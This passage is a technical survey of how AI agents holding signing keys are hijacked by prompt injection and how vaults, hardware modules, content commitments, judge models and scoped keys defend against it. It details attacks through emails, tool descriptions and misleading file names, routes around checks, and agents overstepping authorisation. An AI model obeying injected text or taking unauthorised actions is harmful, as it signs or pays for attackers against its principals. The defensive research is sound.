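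Kukuy's post is first-hand evidence that the attack worked once, but it was a demonstration, and he ended the post by advertising his company's defence. Sambrook and Sovio seem to describe the same event, but they present it as a production framework losing its keys. One of the sources they cite for it, an article in The Hacker News (2026), reports a different theft with a real victim.

Hudson Rock, a security company that tracks stolen data, found that malware on an OpenClaw user's computer had copied device.json, a file containing the private key that OpenClaw uses for pairing devices and signing. A thief could use the key to sign messages as the victim's device, though Hudson Rock doesn't report that anyone did. Its technology chief, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf program active since 2018. The malware had no special module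 for OpenClaw. It copied files whose names or folders looked sensitive, so the thief didn't need to trick the agent.

There is also evidence that extracting secrets by email has become difficult. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to try to make his OpenClaw test agent reveal a secret by emailing it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with written rules against revealing credentials or running commands on instructions from an email. If the attempts had been independent, zero successes in 6,000 would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. They weren't independent, since many people probably tried similar ideas. Professional attackers may also have had no reason to take part.

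It would be a mistake to read the challenge as showing that key files are now safe.

In the Hudson Rock case, malware on the victim's computer read the file directly, so the model's resistance to prompt injection made no difference. Users also hand keys to the agent themselves. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* counted more than 127 OpenClaw add-ons that ask for private keys or passwords, including blockchain wallet keys, and load them into the agent's running process.

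### Vaults and separate signing processes

A software vault stores secrets in encrypted form and releases them to programs that prove their identity, which keeps keys out of project folders. But as Sambrook and Sovio point out, the program that signs still receives the raw key, so a copy of its memory contains the key. Some deployments inject the key into an isolated container and never write it to disk, though a sufficiently privileged process can still read it from memory.

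Collecting secrets in one place also makes that place a target. In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' access keys for many AI services. Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, says the attackers stole SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. He proposes a broker that gives the agent only temporary tokens. One component decides whether to grant a request but holds no credentials, and another issues the token but can't approve requests. In his example, the token lets an agent read performance metrics for 60 seconds.

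Short-lived tokens limit how long an attacker can use a stolen one. They do less against a single bad signature, because 60 seconds is enough time to sign a payment and the payment doesn't expire with the token.

A separate signing process goes further than a vault, because it never releases the key to the program that wants a signature. The most common one on developers' machines is ssh-agent, which comes with OpenSSH and has nothing to do with AI. It keeps a developer's key unlocked for use with git. Other programs connect through a local socket, send data and get a signature back. The protocol has no request that returns the private key.

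A coding agent that runs under her account can normally use the same socket. She can configure ssh-agent to drop the key after a set time or to require her confirmation before each use, but by default it does neither. The original key file usually stays on disk too. If the file has no passphrase, a coding agent that can read it doesn't need ssh-agent.

OpenSSH lets a user forward her SSH agent's socket to a remote server so that programs there can use her key. An administrator of that server can then request signatures in her name while she is connected, but he never gets the key and loses this ability when she logs out.

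Cloud providers offer a similar arrangement over the network. The company creates a key inside the provider's key service, and a program sends the service a message or a hash to sign. The service checks the program's credential, signs, and can log the call. The private key doesn't leave the service in readable form.

The credential, however, is often a secret on the agent's own machine. An attacker who copies a long-lived credential may be able to request signatures from his own computer, even after the company shuts the agent down. Until the company notices, this access is nearly as useful to him as the key. Hartman's short-lived tokens help a great deal. The company can also disable the key at the service, which stops new signatures for all callers at once.

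### Hardware, enclaves and split keys

A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated device that generates keys, stores them and signs with them internally. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small chip in many ordinary computers that can do the same on a modest scale. Programs can use both through PKCS#11, a standard set of calls for finding a key and requesting a signature. The program refers to the key by the opaque handle described earlier, and the device returns the signature.

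The guarantee is strongest for a key the device generated itself. An owner can import an existing key and mark it as non-extractable, but copies made before the import may survive in a backup or on an old laptop. PKCS#11 also doesn't require hardware. SoftHSM, which Sambrook and Sovio used for most of their tests, implements the same calls in ordinary software with no tamper resistance.

Signing in hardware can be slow. In one test, a TPM took about 341 milliseconds per signature, compared with about 1 millisecond for SoftHSM. When 20 agents requested signatures at the same time, 67 of 100 calls failed, mainly because the chip took so long that the agents' sessions or quotas ran out. A company with many agents would need a faster device or fewer agents per key.

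A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor, or a separate processor, whose memory the main operating system can't read. Some enclaves can run the company's own code next to the key, so the code can check a payment limit before it signs, whereas an ordinary TPM key signs whatever hash it receives. Enclaves can also prove to an outsider which code they are running, which is called attestation. Some enclaves are vulnerable because they share a processor with the attacker's programs. In 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the attestation keys of Intel's SGX enclaves. A dedicated HSM may therefore be the better choice if the only goal is to protect the key.

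The last option is to split the key among several machines, which compute signatures together without any of them assembling the whole key. An attacker who breaks into one machine gets a share that can't sign anything by itself. But if the other machines join in whenever the agent asks, a redirected agent still gets its signature, so splitting the key protects against misuse only if some of the machines check requests independently.

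### The side door

Suppose a company keeps its key in hardware, behind a program that inspects each request from the agent and rejects suspicious ones. A developer on the same machine wants to sign her own commits, so she points her SSH configuration to the hardware with one added line, then turns on automatic signing in git. Git now signs her commits with the hardware key.

The agent can run shell commands on that machine. If injected text leads it to run `git commit`, git passes the request to OpenSSH, which passes it to the hardware, which signs the commit. The key is as safe from extraction as before, but the checking program never receives the request, so its checks don't protect commits.

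Sambrook and Sovio include this configuration in their own design as a convenience, but they warn that the two paths "must therefore never share a key". They recommend separate keys for people and agents, or separate hardware slots with different PINs, and advise keeping the SSH configuration off any machine the agent can reach.

The prototype's checked commit tool signs the hash of the files and the commit message but leaves out the parent commit and the dates, so Git can't verify the result as a normal commit signature. A developer who wants GitHub's "Verified" badge on the agent's work would have to extend the prototype or use the unchecked path, which makes that path tempting.

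An agent may have other routes to a signature that are easy to overlook, such as a forgotten copy of the key file, an ssh-agent socket, or a cloud credential with signing rights in an environment variable. The email agent from the previous section can also get the domain's signature just by sending mail. A company that wants its checks to cover every signature has to find all of these routes, including those that don't look like signing tools.

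### Adobe, 2012

In September 2012 Adobe announced that someone had signed malicious programs with its certificate. *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th* (Esler, 2012) quotes the company's explanation. Attackers had broken into a build server, a machine that turns source code into finished programs and sends them for signing. The server could request signatures but had no other rights over Adobe's keys. Adobe believed that the attackers requested signatures "via the standard protocol used for valid Adobe software", and said that the private key "was not extracted from the HSM" (hardware security module).

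According to Adobe, the attackers got valid signatures while the key stayed in the hardware. Adobe had an interest in saying so, and even Esler, who trusted its security chief, warned that nobody outside the company could know the full extent of the damage. The known dates weakly support Adobe's account. Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012) lists three signed files belonging to two malicious tools, all with timestamps from 25 and 26 July. A thief with a copy of the key could have continued signing for weeks, though he might also have chosen to stop.

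The Next Web's *Adobe finds a code-signing server has been hacked* (2012) reported the security company F-Secure's claim that the certificate had signed over 5,000 pieces of malware. Adobe's advisory, updated a week later, still listed only the two tools. The larger number may be a count of all files signed with the certificate, most of them legitimate.

According to The Next Web, Adobe shut down its signing system within minutes of receiving one of the tools, which stopped any new signatures. This was the main benefit Adobe got from keeping the key in hardware. The rest of the cleanup was much like the cleanup after a key theft. On 4 October, ten weeks after the attackers signed their files, Adobe revoked the certificate for everything signed after 10 July. It had to reissue legitimate products that used the same certificate, and its *Guidance for IT administrators* told administrators to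 install the new versions. Recipients could not tell the attackers' signatures from Adobe's own, because the same key had made both.

Revocation didn't fully solve the problem either. A comment under Esler's post quotes Adobe as saying the tools still ran in its tests after it moved the certificate to Windows' list of untrusted certificates.

The build server's account could read the source code of only one Adobe product, yet the signing service accepted two programs from it that weren't Adobe products. The HSM protected the key but had no information about which files Adobe wanted to sign. While designing a replacement for the service, Adobe had people check offline that each file was Adobe software before signing it.

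An agent with access to an HSM puts its owner in much the same position, except that the attacker can send an email instead of breaking into a server. In Sambrook and Sovio's tests, models with a hardware-style keystore and no further checks still signed files specified in injected text. Because the key is isolated, the owner can end such an attack by cutting off the agent, and the attacker gets signatures but not the key.

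## Checking the content before the key is used

Adobe's hardware signed the attackers' programs because the signing service had no record of which files Adobe wanted signed. An agent's signer usually lacks such a record too. The fix is a component outside the agent's control that holds a record of what the principal wants signed and can refuse everything else. Sambrook and Sovio built one, the Agent Kernel, for their August 2026 study and then attacked it. The kernel sits between the agent and a hardware keystore. The agent still has signing tools, but each call goes to the kernel, which can pass it on, refuse it or ask a person.

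### Two commits, five layers

The study's running example is a coding agent that has to sign a git commit. In one variant the patch is known before the agent starts, while in the other the agent still has to write it. Both requests go through the same five layers.

The first two layers establish who is asking. When the session starts, the agent and the kernel's session service agree on a temporary key, and the service issues an encrypted token. The token lists the tools the agent may call, caps the number of signatures (15 in the tests), expires after a set time (300 seconds) and contains the user's request word for word. The kernel locks that request so nothing the agent reads later can change it. Sambrook and Sovio attacked these layers directly, without a model. They replayed an old handshake, altered a byte of the token, tried to overwrite the stored request and asked for more signatures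 than the cap allowed. They tried each attack 20 times, and all 80 attempts failed. But an injected signing request comes from the right agent in the right session, so these layers let it through.

The next two layers examine the request itself, and the kernel treats the two commits differently. If the patch is known, the kernel checks its hash against the one already on file. If the agent has to write the patch, the kernel has no hash to check against, so it relies on weaker safeguards. A second model judges whether the request fits the user's words, a marker records whether the session has fetched anything from outside, and a fixed rule sends every signing request that has no hash on file to a person. The second model runs first, so it can block a crude attack before the developer gets a notification.

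The fifth layer is the keystore, which signs whatever gets that far and returns only the signature.

Suppose a README tells the agent to sign a different set of files. If the patch is known, the kernel refuses within milliseconds without anyone having to act. Otherwise, the developer may get a prompt and has to recognise the problem herself.

### What the content commitment fixes

The hash in the first variant is a *content commitment*. The principal's own software starts the agent and, before the agent takes its first step, gives the kernel the exact content the principal wants signed. For a document, that content is the file. For a commit, it is git's hash of all the project's files, plus the commit message. It excludes the parent commit and the dates, which aren't settled until someone makes the commit.

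If m\* is the content the principal chose, the kernel stores

C = SHA-256(m\*)

and when the agent later asks for a signature on some m, the request can go ahead only if SHA-256(m) = C. In the forgery game, the attacker could add any message he liked to Q by talking the agent into requesting it. Now the oracle answers for m\* and nothing else. To get another message signed, he would need one with the same SHA-256 hash, and no one knows a practical way to find one.

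The agent can't replace C because Sambrook and Sovio split the kernel's functions into two groups. The agent can call only the functions for listing keys, reading files, fetching pages and signing. Only the principal's software can call the functions that set the commitment, fix the user's request and approve pending signatures. Without that split, a redirected agent could commit to the attacker's file and then sign it, much as the Kilo Code assistant could edit its own list of blocked commands.

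The protection depends more on when the hash is computed than on the hash itself. If the agent computed the hash after reading its mail, the hash would match the attacker's file. A full copy of the document, kept somewhere the agent can't write to, would work as well as a hash if the principal saved it before the attacker's text arrived. Sambrook and Sovio make the same point and suggest extending the idea to payments by committing to an amount and a recipient before the agent reads the invoice.

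That suggestion is hard to follow because the finance director usually learns the amount from the invoice. If she has paid the supplier before, she may know its account number and could commit to that. For a new supplier, she would have to take the number from the same untrusted invoice or telephone someone.

An attacker can also get in before the commitment. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested this in a pipeline of several agents. A coordinating model reads the user's request and turns each requirement into a quotation plus a condition that code can check. Ordinary code signs the list, and later code checks the final decision against it. When an attacker altered the list after signing, the signature check caught it every time, and no run with a signed list ended in a decision that broke the user's requirements. With an unsigned list and the model Qwen3-8B, 79.2%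 of runs did. (The signed pipeline achieved this by refusing to act, so the attacker could still stop the work.)

They then added one hostile line to what the coordinator read before signing. The share of runs that ended in a violation rose with all three models.

| Model | No attack | One line injected before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

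In every violation under this attack, the list was already corrupt when the code signed it. The models were small and the tasks synthetic, so a stronger coordinator might do much better, but the signature would not be the reason. Sambrook and Sovio's design is less exposed because the principal supplies the content and no model has to interpret it. The principal can still commit to a contract that someone has already altered, and the hash will then protect the altered version.

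### The main experiment

Sambrook and Sovio built their attacks with a wrapper from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. The wrapper presents the hostile instruction as an important message from the user. They inserted four goals of their own: get a file called budget_leak.txt signed, get a poisoned contract signed, get another file signed before the real task begins, and read out a private key. They combined each goal with three user tasks to make 12 scenarios, and ran each scenario four times on each of three models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). They did this both with and without the kernel, for 144 runs each. In both cases, the system prompt told the model to follow all instructions.

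| Attack | Runs | Success without the kernel | Success with it | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a substitute file | 72 | 22.2% | 0% | Hash mismatch |
| Sign another file before the task | 36 | 5.6% | 0% | Hash mismatch |
| Read out the key | 36 | 22.2% | 0% | No key file to read |
| All | 144 | 18.1% | 0% | |

"Without the kernel" covers two baselines. In the signing attacks, the agent still called the hardware-style keystore but the checks were off. Those runs tested whether isolating the key is enough, and it wasn't. In the key-theft runs described earlier, the key was in an ordinary folder, to test whether isolation prevents theft.

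The headline drop from 18.1% to 0% therefore reflects both storing the key elsewhere and checking content. The effect of the checks alone shows in the signing runs, where successes fell from 18 of 108 (16.7%) to zero.

The team also ran a fourth model, Minimax-M27, but left it out of the totals because it followed the injection in only 1 of 48 runs, leaving the kernel almost nothing to prevent. That is fair for measuring the kernel's effect, but an estimate of how often agents fall for this attack should include the fourth model, which lowers the baseline to 27 in 192 runs, about 14%.

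The baseline also varies for reasons that have little to do with security. Qwen signed the substitute file in 11 of 24 runs. DeepSeek signed it in 1 of 24 but was far more likely than Qwen to read out the key. When gpt-oss-120b ran on a different hosting service, attackers succeeded 21.7% of the time instead of 14.6%, and a different kind of attack worked best.

With the kernel on, the 95% confidence interval for attack success has an upper limit of 2.6%. That figure treats the runs as 144 independent samples, but they were 12 scenarios repeated with the models' randomness turned down. This hardly matters here, because a hash comparison doesn't have a success rate in the way a model does. The runs mostly confirm that the code works as intended, and another thousand would add little. The experiment doesn't measure how often principals know the content in advance, which matters much more to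 anyone deploying the kernel.

The team also ran four harmless tasks to test whether the kernel blocks legitimate work. With the kernel on, the models attempted 10 of the 12 possible runs and finished all 10. The other two were tasks that began with an email, which gpt-oss-120b declined with or without the kernel. Ten runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about a quarter. In the task where the agent had to find the documents to sign in an inbox, the kernel required a person's approval, which the test software simulated and always gave.

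The scenarios also cover only a small part of what agents do. The authors chose all three user tasks and four goals, and nobody adapted the injection template after seeing it fail. Most runs used SoftHSM, the software emulator, but this probably matters least because the kernel compares the hash before the request reaches any device, and the team's integration tests also passed on a TPM chip.

### Instructions hidden in tool descriptions

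An agent learns what a tool does from a description that the tool's provider writes. A malicious provider can put an instruction in that description, so the attack doesn't need a malicious email or web page. Sambrook and Sovio tested this with MCPTox, a published collection of such attacks. The original attacks, which target ordinary file, web and mail tools, worked 36.7% to 48.3% of the time on the three models they tested. When they rewrote all 32 templates to target signing tools, the rate dropped to between 3.1% and 9.4%.

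So they wrote three descriptions of their own, which redirected the signature to a file the attacker chose. gpt-oss-120b followed them in all nine runs, DeepSeek in eight and Qwen in none. When a hash was on file, no attack succeeded on any model. The kernel checks only whether what the agent asks it to sign matches the hash, so it doesn't matter how the instruction reached the model.

They then repeated the attack in the harder setting, where the user makes a request such as "process my inbox and sign what needs signing" and no hash exists. Without the kernel's rule, the attacker got his file signed in 86.7% of gpt-oss-120b's runs and all of DeepSeek's. With the rule, he got it signed in none. The judge had approved all 264 signing calls, while the kernel stopped 132 requests by referring each one to a person.

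However, no person answered those 132 referrals. The kernel refuses a request if no one answers before the timeout, so the zero is the result for a developer who approves nothing. A tired developer who approves every request would have let all 132 through.

### Asking a second model

The kernel's judge is Selene Mini, a small model fine-tuned to grade other models' output. The kernel gives it a short record that includes the user's request and the file name, but not the suspicious document or the agent's explanation. Injected text can reach the judge only through the file name, which the agent supplies and an attacker can choose.

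Sambrook and Sovio tested the judge alone by switching off the hash and the rule about asking a person. They ran each case 30 times per model.

| User's request | Name of the attacker's file | gpt-oss-120b, without and with judge | DeepSeek, without and with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names contract.txt | appendix_b.txt | 90.0%, 0% | 90.0%, 0% |
| Names contract.txt | contract_v2_final_approved.txt | 76.7%, 80.0% | 73.3%, 66.7% |
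| Names no file | appendix_b.txt | 63.3%, 66.7% | not run |

The judge blocked every attempt to substitute a file with an unrelated name, but it blocked none of the 60 runs in which the attacker chose a plausible name. In those runs, the file's name made it look like a newer version of the requested contract. Honest colleagues often name files that way, and the judge couldn't open the file to check.

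The judge had looked better in an earlier test, where it cut attack success from 78.3% to zero in 60 runs against budget_leak.txt. But its instructions were to block names containing words such as "leak", so a simple word filter would have done as well.

When the user names no file, the judge has nothing to compare the chosen file with, because any file in the inbox is consistent with "sign what needs signing". A more capable judge with the same record couldn't tell the attacker's file from the right one either. Letting the judge read the documents would give it more evidence, but would also expose it to the injected text.

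Companies have built products on the same idea. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a "User Alignment Critic", a separate model that receives only metadata about the browser agent's proposed action and can veto it. Google Cloud promises that the critic vetoes a hijacked action instantly. Parker is more cautious and acknowledges that the critic has less context, but he gives no failure rate. The metadata can still include text that an attacker wrote, as the contract's file name did.

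Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the coding agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or its tools' output. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated an earlier remark as permission. For instance, asking the agent to clean up a pull request doesn't authorise it to overwrite the branch's history.

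That figure comes from overeager agents, not attackers, but for signing it matters more that the classifier can't determine where a value came from. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", it can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it made up. For a payment, it would receive a bank account number and an instruction to settle this week's invoices, but nothing to show whether the account belongs to a supplier or a thief.

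Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports newer results for the classifier, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a controlled study. After improvements, it missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a safety company. With the classifier on, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models. This is weaker evidence for the classifier than it seems, because only 0.09% of attempts in the same evaluation succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

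Two studies compare a model's verdict with a check in code. In Chen and colleagues' test with Qwen3-8B, the code caught 78.7% of the same 61 bad decisions of which the model caught 59.0%, and it raised far fewer false alarms. With gpt-oss-20b there were only four bad decisions, and the two did equally well. In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed proposed cryptocurrency transactions and stopped 58.3% of 60 attacks. A program that worked out each transaction's effect on the wallet and attached conditions to the transaction stopped 93.3%. Opus allowed every deposit into a fake bridge, which looks exactly like a deposit into a real one. It did better on large trades that set no minimum price, refusing all five before anyone had exploited them.

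Judges are also slow. On ordinary software keys, Sambrook and Sovio's kernel took about 10 milliseconds per request without the judge and about 1.07 seconds with it. With 20 agents signing at once, the average wait with the judge rose to 23.6 seconds, because one copy of the model handled the requests one at a time on an inexpensive graphics card. The hash check took 168 milliseconds under the same load. More hardware would shorten the queue, but the team intends the system for signing commits and documents, not for programs that sign thousands of requests.

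Sambrook and Sovio don't rely on the judge for any guarantee. They keep it because each attack it blocks saves a person a notification. That reasoning seems right for careless attackers, but an attacker who has read their results will choose a file name likely to get past the judge.

### Marking what the agent has read

Taint marking means labelling data from an untrusted source and passing the label on to whatever the data influences. In the kernel, the function that fetches web pages marks the whole session before it returns the page, and the agent can't remove the mark. From then on, any signing request from that session needs a person's approval. A request can skip that approval only if the session is unmarked, the judge approves the request, and its hash is on file. The mark seems redundant when the hash matches, because outside text can't have changed content that the principal fixed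 before the text arrived.

Reading a local file leaves the session unmarked, on the grounds that the principal controls the folder. The test emails were local files, so taint marking did not contribute to the 0% result in the main experiment. Real invoices often end up in local folders too, and reading them there would not mark the session either.

The label can also get lost. An agent could fetch a hostile page, write its text to a file, and later read the file back as trusted local content. Because the label is attached to the session, this would matter most when a later session opens the file. Sambrook and Sovio's kernel avoids the problem by giving the agent no tool for writing files. A coding agent can hardly work without one, so a practical version would need to label the files themselves, which they leave to future work.

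The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in agent memory and calls it *safety attribute laundering*. Information loses its source when the agent rewrites it, and then appears to have more authority than it should. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a stranger's text can turn into a note that looks like the user's preference. A filter for suspicious phrases can't catch this note, because the note no longer contains any.

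*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) defines the failure formally. A defence D that gives each stored item x a trust level is malleable if some rewriting τ raises that level without the user's consent, so that D(τ(x)) > D(x). The paper's remedy is to give every note the lowest trust level of anything that went into it, and to do the same for the output of a trusted tool that has handled untrusted input.

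*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that attackers' success rate returned to 100% when they passed false information through a tool the agent trusted. The rate fell to 0% when the information kept its low trust level after passing through the tool, but the agent then also ignored a true correction from a low-trust source.

*PROVISO* (2026) is stricter and treats everything the agent produces after reading outside content, including its reasoning, as outside content too. That would close the route through files. But a coding agent reads documentation within minutes of starting, and if every later signature needs a person's approval, the marking mostly adds prompts.

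### When nobody knows the content in advance

The principal can't supply a hash for a patch the agent still has to write, or for a payment whose amount is on the invoice. She may still know something about what the result should look like, and several designs are meant to use that knowledge.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) states the general goal that every action should result from an authenticated user's instruction. *SIEVE* (2025) approximates this by building a graph of the expected actions from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. An action passes mechanically if it matches exactly one step and all the values the graph specifies. A model judges everything else, including any value that depends on free text. For the coding agent, the graph could presumably require a single commit to a particular project, but the model would still have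 to judge the patch itself.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes checking each field of an action before it runs. The evidence for the field, the permission for that exact effect and the particular call must all refer to the same record. An agent could quote an account number from an invoice in a summary, but it couldn't use the number as the payee unless something with authority over that field released it, so the system's reliability depends on whatever releases the number.

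Chen and colleagues tried to repair the weak step in their pipeline by checking the list of requirements before signing it. The check blocked every injected violation, but it also refused 45.8% of legitimate requests with Qwen3-8B, 22.2% with gemma-4-12b and 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b. They built its word lists from the attack templates, so new attacks would probably get past it more often.

Knowing exactly what a blockchain transaction contains isn't enough to judge whether it is safe to sign, because the same signed bytes can have different effects depending on when they run. *Proof-Gated Signing* gives the example of a trading pool whose owner replaces its code after the wallet has checked the transaction. Simulating transactions before signing missed all 50 attacks of this general kind. Opus approved two of the five code-replacement attacks without seeing the simulation and all five when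 shown it, since the simulation had run before the owner replaced the code.

*Proof-Gated Signing* therefore attaches conditions to the signed transaction, such as a minimum change in each of the wallet's balances. The wallet's own contract checks these conditions as the transaction executes and cancels the whole transaction if any of them fails. None of the 50 attackers gained anything. Over the whole test, the system prevented 131 of 140 attacks and allowed 117 of 120 harmless transactions. Each check took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and the system added some network fees. The other nine attacks drained money through many small losses that each satisfied the policy. The same researcher wrote the attacks and the defence, and he warns against treating these rates as forecasts.

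The conditions work only for signatures that go into a transaction from the wallet. They don't cover permits, which are signed messages that let someone else move the owner's tokens later. If the agent can sign permits, the wallet needs a separate check for them.

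## Limiting what a key may sign

A principal who can't fix the exact content in advance can still use a *scoped key*, which is a key, or a delegation from one, whose signatures count only for stated purposes, recipients, amounts or periods. The finance director doesn't know what this week's invoices will say, but she knows that the agent should pay suppliers up to some total and never needs to sign a software release.

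To enforce a limit, the signer can refuse to sign, the verifier (such as a bank) can reject the signed request, or, on a blockchain, a contract (a program that the network runs) can block the transaction. The choice matters most when a thief copies the key, because he can sign without the owner's signer and avoid its limits, but limits enforced by the verifier or a contract still apply.

### One key for one purpose

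In *Robustness principles for public key protocols* (1995), Anderson and Needham advise designers to avoid using the same key for two purposes, and never to let an opponent use them as an oracle when they sign or decrypt data.

In RSA, a widely used public-key system, signing and decrypting are the same calculation, m^d mod n, where d is the secret number. Suppose a server uses one RSA key for both and proves its identity by decrypting any challenge a client sends. An attacker can send the number he wants signed as the challenge, and if nothing in the format separates the two uses, the server's answer is a signature. Anderson and Needham found this problem in a protocol published by Woo and Lam, in which an attacker could impersonate the key server if it decrypted and signed with the same key.

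An attacker may even design the key's second use. *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack* (Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner, 1998) describes an attacker who writes a new protocol that shares key material with an existing one. The new protocol can be very strong on its own and still make the old one vulnerable. Agents are susceptible to this attack because they often use unfamiliar services. A malicious website could ask a company's agent to prove its identity by signing a challenge, then send a challenge that the company's bank would accept as a payment order once signed.

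If an agent logs in to websites with one key and pays with another, a login signature can't authorize a payment. The bank has only the payment key on file and rejects anything signed with the login key. The bank enforces this limit, so it holds even if someone steals the login key. The signer can restrict the agent further by giving it handles only to the keys its task requires.

### Naming the purpose in the signed bytes

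When one key has to serve several applications, as a cryptocurrency wallet's key usually does, the signed bytes can include the name of the intended application. Cryptographers call this domain separation.

Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans, in *EIP 712*, a standard for signing structured data on Ethereum, consider two applications that happen to use the same message format, such as Transfer(from, to, amount). Suppose one is a game that moves worthless points and the other moves money. A hostile page gets the agent to sign a transfer of 9,000 points to a player called X. If the signed bytes contain only the message, then

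h = H(Transfer, company, X, 9000) and σ = Sign(SK, h)

Both applications compute the same h, so σ verifies in both. X submits σ to the second application and collects 9,000 units of real money.

The standard prevents this by adding a domain separator d, a 256-bit value computed from details such as the application's name, its version, the network and the address of the contract that will check the signature. The signer signs a single hash of a fixed prefix, d and the message hash. The game and the payment application have different values of d, so a signature made for the game fails in the payment application. The contract that checks the signature enforces this limit, but the wallet may help by refusing to sign when the network used to compute d isn't the one it is connected to.

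Ethereum wallets once signed plain messages exactly as given, so signing a message that consisted of an encoded transaction produced a valid signature on that transaction. An agent allowed to sign messages but not transactions could therefore have signed both. Developers fixed this by adding to each message a prefix that no encoded transaction starts with.

Domain separation doesn't stop one application from accepting the same signed message twice. Bloemen and colleagues leave replay protection to the application, which has to reject repeats or make them harmless.

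SSH keys have the same sharing problem, since they are used for both logins and signing. *Lightweight Secure Shell (SSH) Signature Format* (Kinne, Miller and Josefsson, 2026), a draft standard, documents the format OpenSSH uses, which puts two safeguards in the signed bytes. The bytes begin with the letters SSHSIG, so nobody can pass off a file signature as a login. A namespace after those letters identifies the use, such as signing files or git commits.

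The namespace helps only if the verifier checks it. According to the GitLab bug report *SSH Signature verification does not consider the namespace*, GitLab did not check it when verifying commit signatures. Suppose an agent is allowed to use a developer's key to sign documents but not commits, and an attacker gets it to sign a "document" whose text is exactly a commit record. A verifier that ignores the namespace could show that commit as signed by the developer. The report mentions no actual attack.

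Including an application's name, or namespace, in the signed bytes does not limit which signatures the agent can request. An attacker who wants a payment will have the agent request a signature under the payment application's name. On a developer's machine, a redirected coding agent with access to the ssh-agent socket could use the same key to obtain a commit signature, a file signature or a server login. To prevent this, the signer has to choose the namespace itself, or the developer has to give the agent a different key.

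### Limiting amounts, recipients and time

Keys for ordinary web services often come with limits, such as read-only access. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) contrasts them with blockchain keys, which are bearer assets, meaning that whoever can sign with the key controls the funds. Newer wallets can change this by having a contract hold the funds and decide which signatures to accept. ERC-4337, an Ethereum standard for such wallets, separates the right to authorise a transaction from ownership of the main key.

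The owner of such a wallet can give an agent a *session key*, which is a temporary key registered with the wallet's contract. When she registers it, she sets which applications it may use, how much it may spend and when it expires. The agent signs with this key, and the contract enforces the limits on each transaction. The agent has no access to the main key.

Outside blockchains, the bank can enforce a cap or a list of allowed recipients, or the company's own signer can do so before the order goes out. A list that contains only known suppliers' accounts stops the invoice attack, because account X isn't on it. It also blocks payments to a new supplier until someone adds the supplier's account. An attacker would then try to get X added, so the agent must not be able to edit the list.

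Companies also need to pass limited authority from one agent to another. *Macaroons*, a type of access token, let any holder reduce the token's authority but never increase it. A server with a secret K issues a token with the tag

t₀ = HMAC(K, id)

where HMAC is a hash that depends on a secret and id identifies the token. To pass on less authority, the holder writes a restriction r, such as "only invoices from March", and computes t₁ = HMAC(t₀, r). She hands over id, r and t₁ but keeps t₀. The recipient can add further restrictions in the same way, but removing r would require working out t₀ from t₁, which HMAC makes infeasible. The server recomputes the chain from K and enforces every restriction in it.

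*Delegation Without Trust* tests a related design in which a broker outside the model issues each narrower token and checks every tool call. A token works only for the program it was issued to, and revoking it also disables the tokens derived from it. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 out of 8,100 actions, while one given the main agent's credential could reach all of them. That difference follows largely from the set-up, since the main agent's credential covered every action. The more useful result is that the sub-agent's reach depends on its task and doesn't grow with the size of the company's systems. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind.

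The broker has one acknowledged weak point: an attacker who can impersonate the program a token belongs to can use the stolen token.

| Limit | Who enforces it | Does it hold if a thief copies the key or token? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate key for each use | The verifier | Yes |
| Domain separator or namespace | The verifier | No, the thief can sign under any name |
| Session key | The wallet's contract | Yes |
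| Spending cap or recipient list | Bank, contract or signer | Yes, unless only the signer enforces it |
| Expiry date | The verifier or contract | Yes, if the thief can't renew the key |
| Narrowing delegation | The server or broker that checks the token | Yes, and binding it to one program may stop him using it at all |

### Working out the worst case

A cap lets the owner calculate her maximum loss without estimating how often the model is fooled. Suppose the bank allows the agent's key to spend at most c per period, and the attacker can use the key in n periods before she revokes it. His total gain L satisfies

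L ≤ c × n

If the cap is 2,000 euros a day and nobody notices for five days, the company loses at most 10,000 euros. The attacker's original order for 9,000 euros would fail, but he could ask for 2,000 euros on each of the five days.

The number of periods is easy to underestimate. If the cap resets at midnight and the company takes 48 hours to notice, an attack that starts at noon on Monday ends at noon on Wednesday and can use three days' allowance, or 6,000 euros. In general, a delay of length T can overlap up to ⌈T/p⌉ + 1 periods of length p. A rolling limit, which always counts the previous 24 hours, would keep the loss in this example close to two days' allowance.

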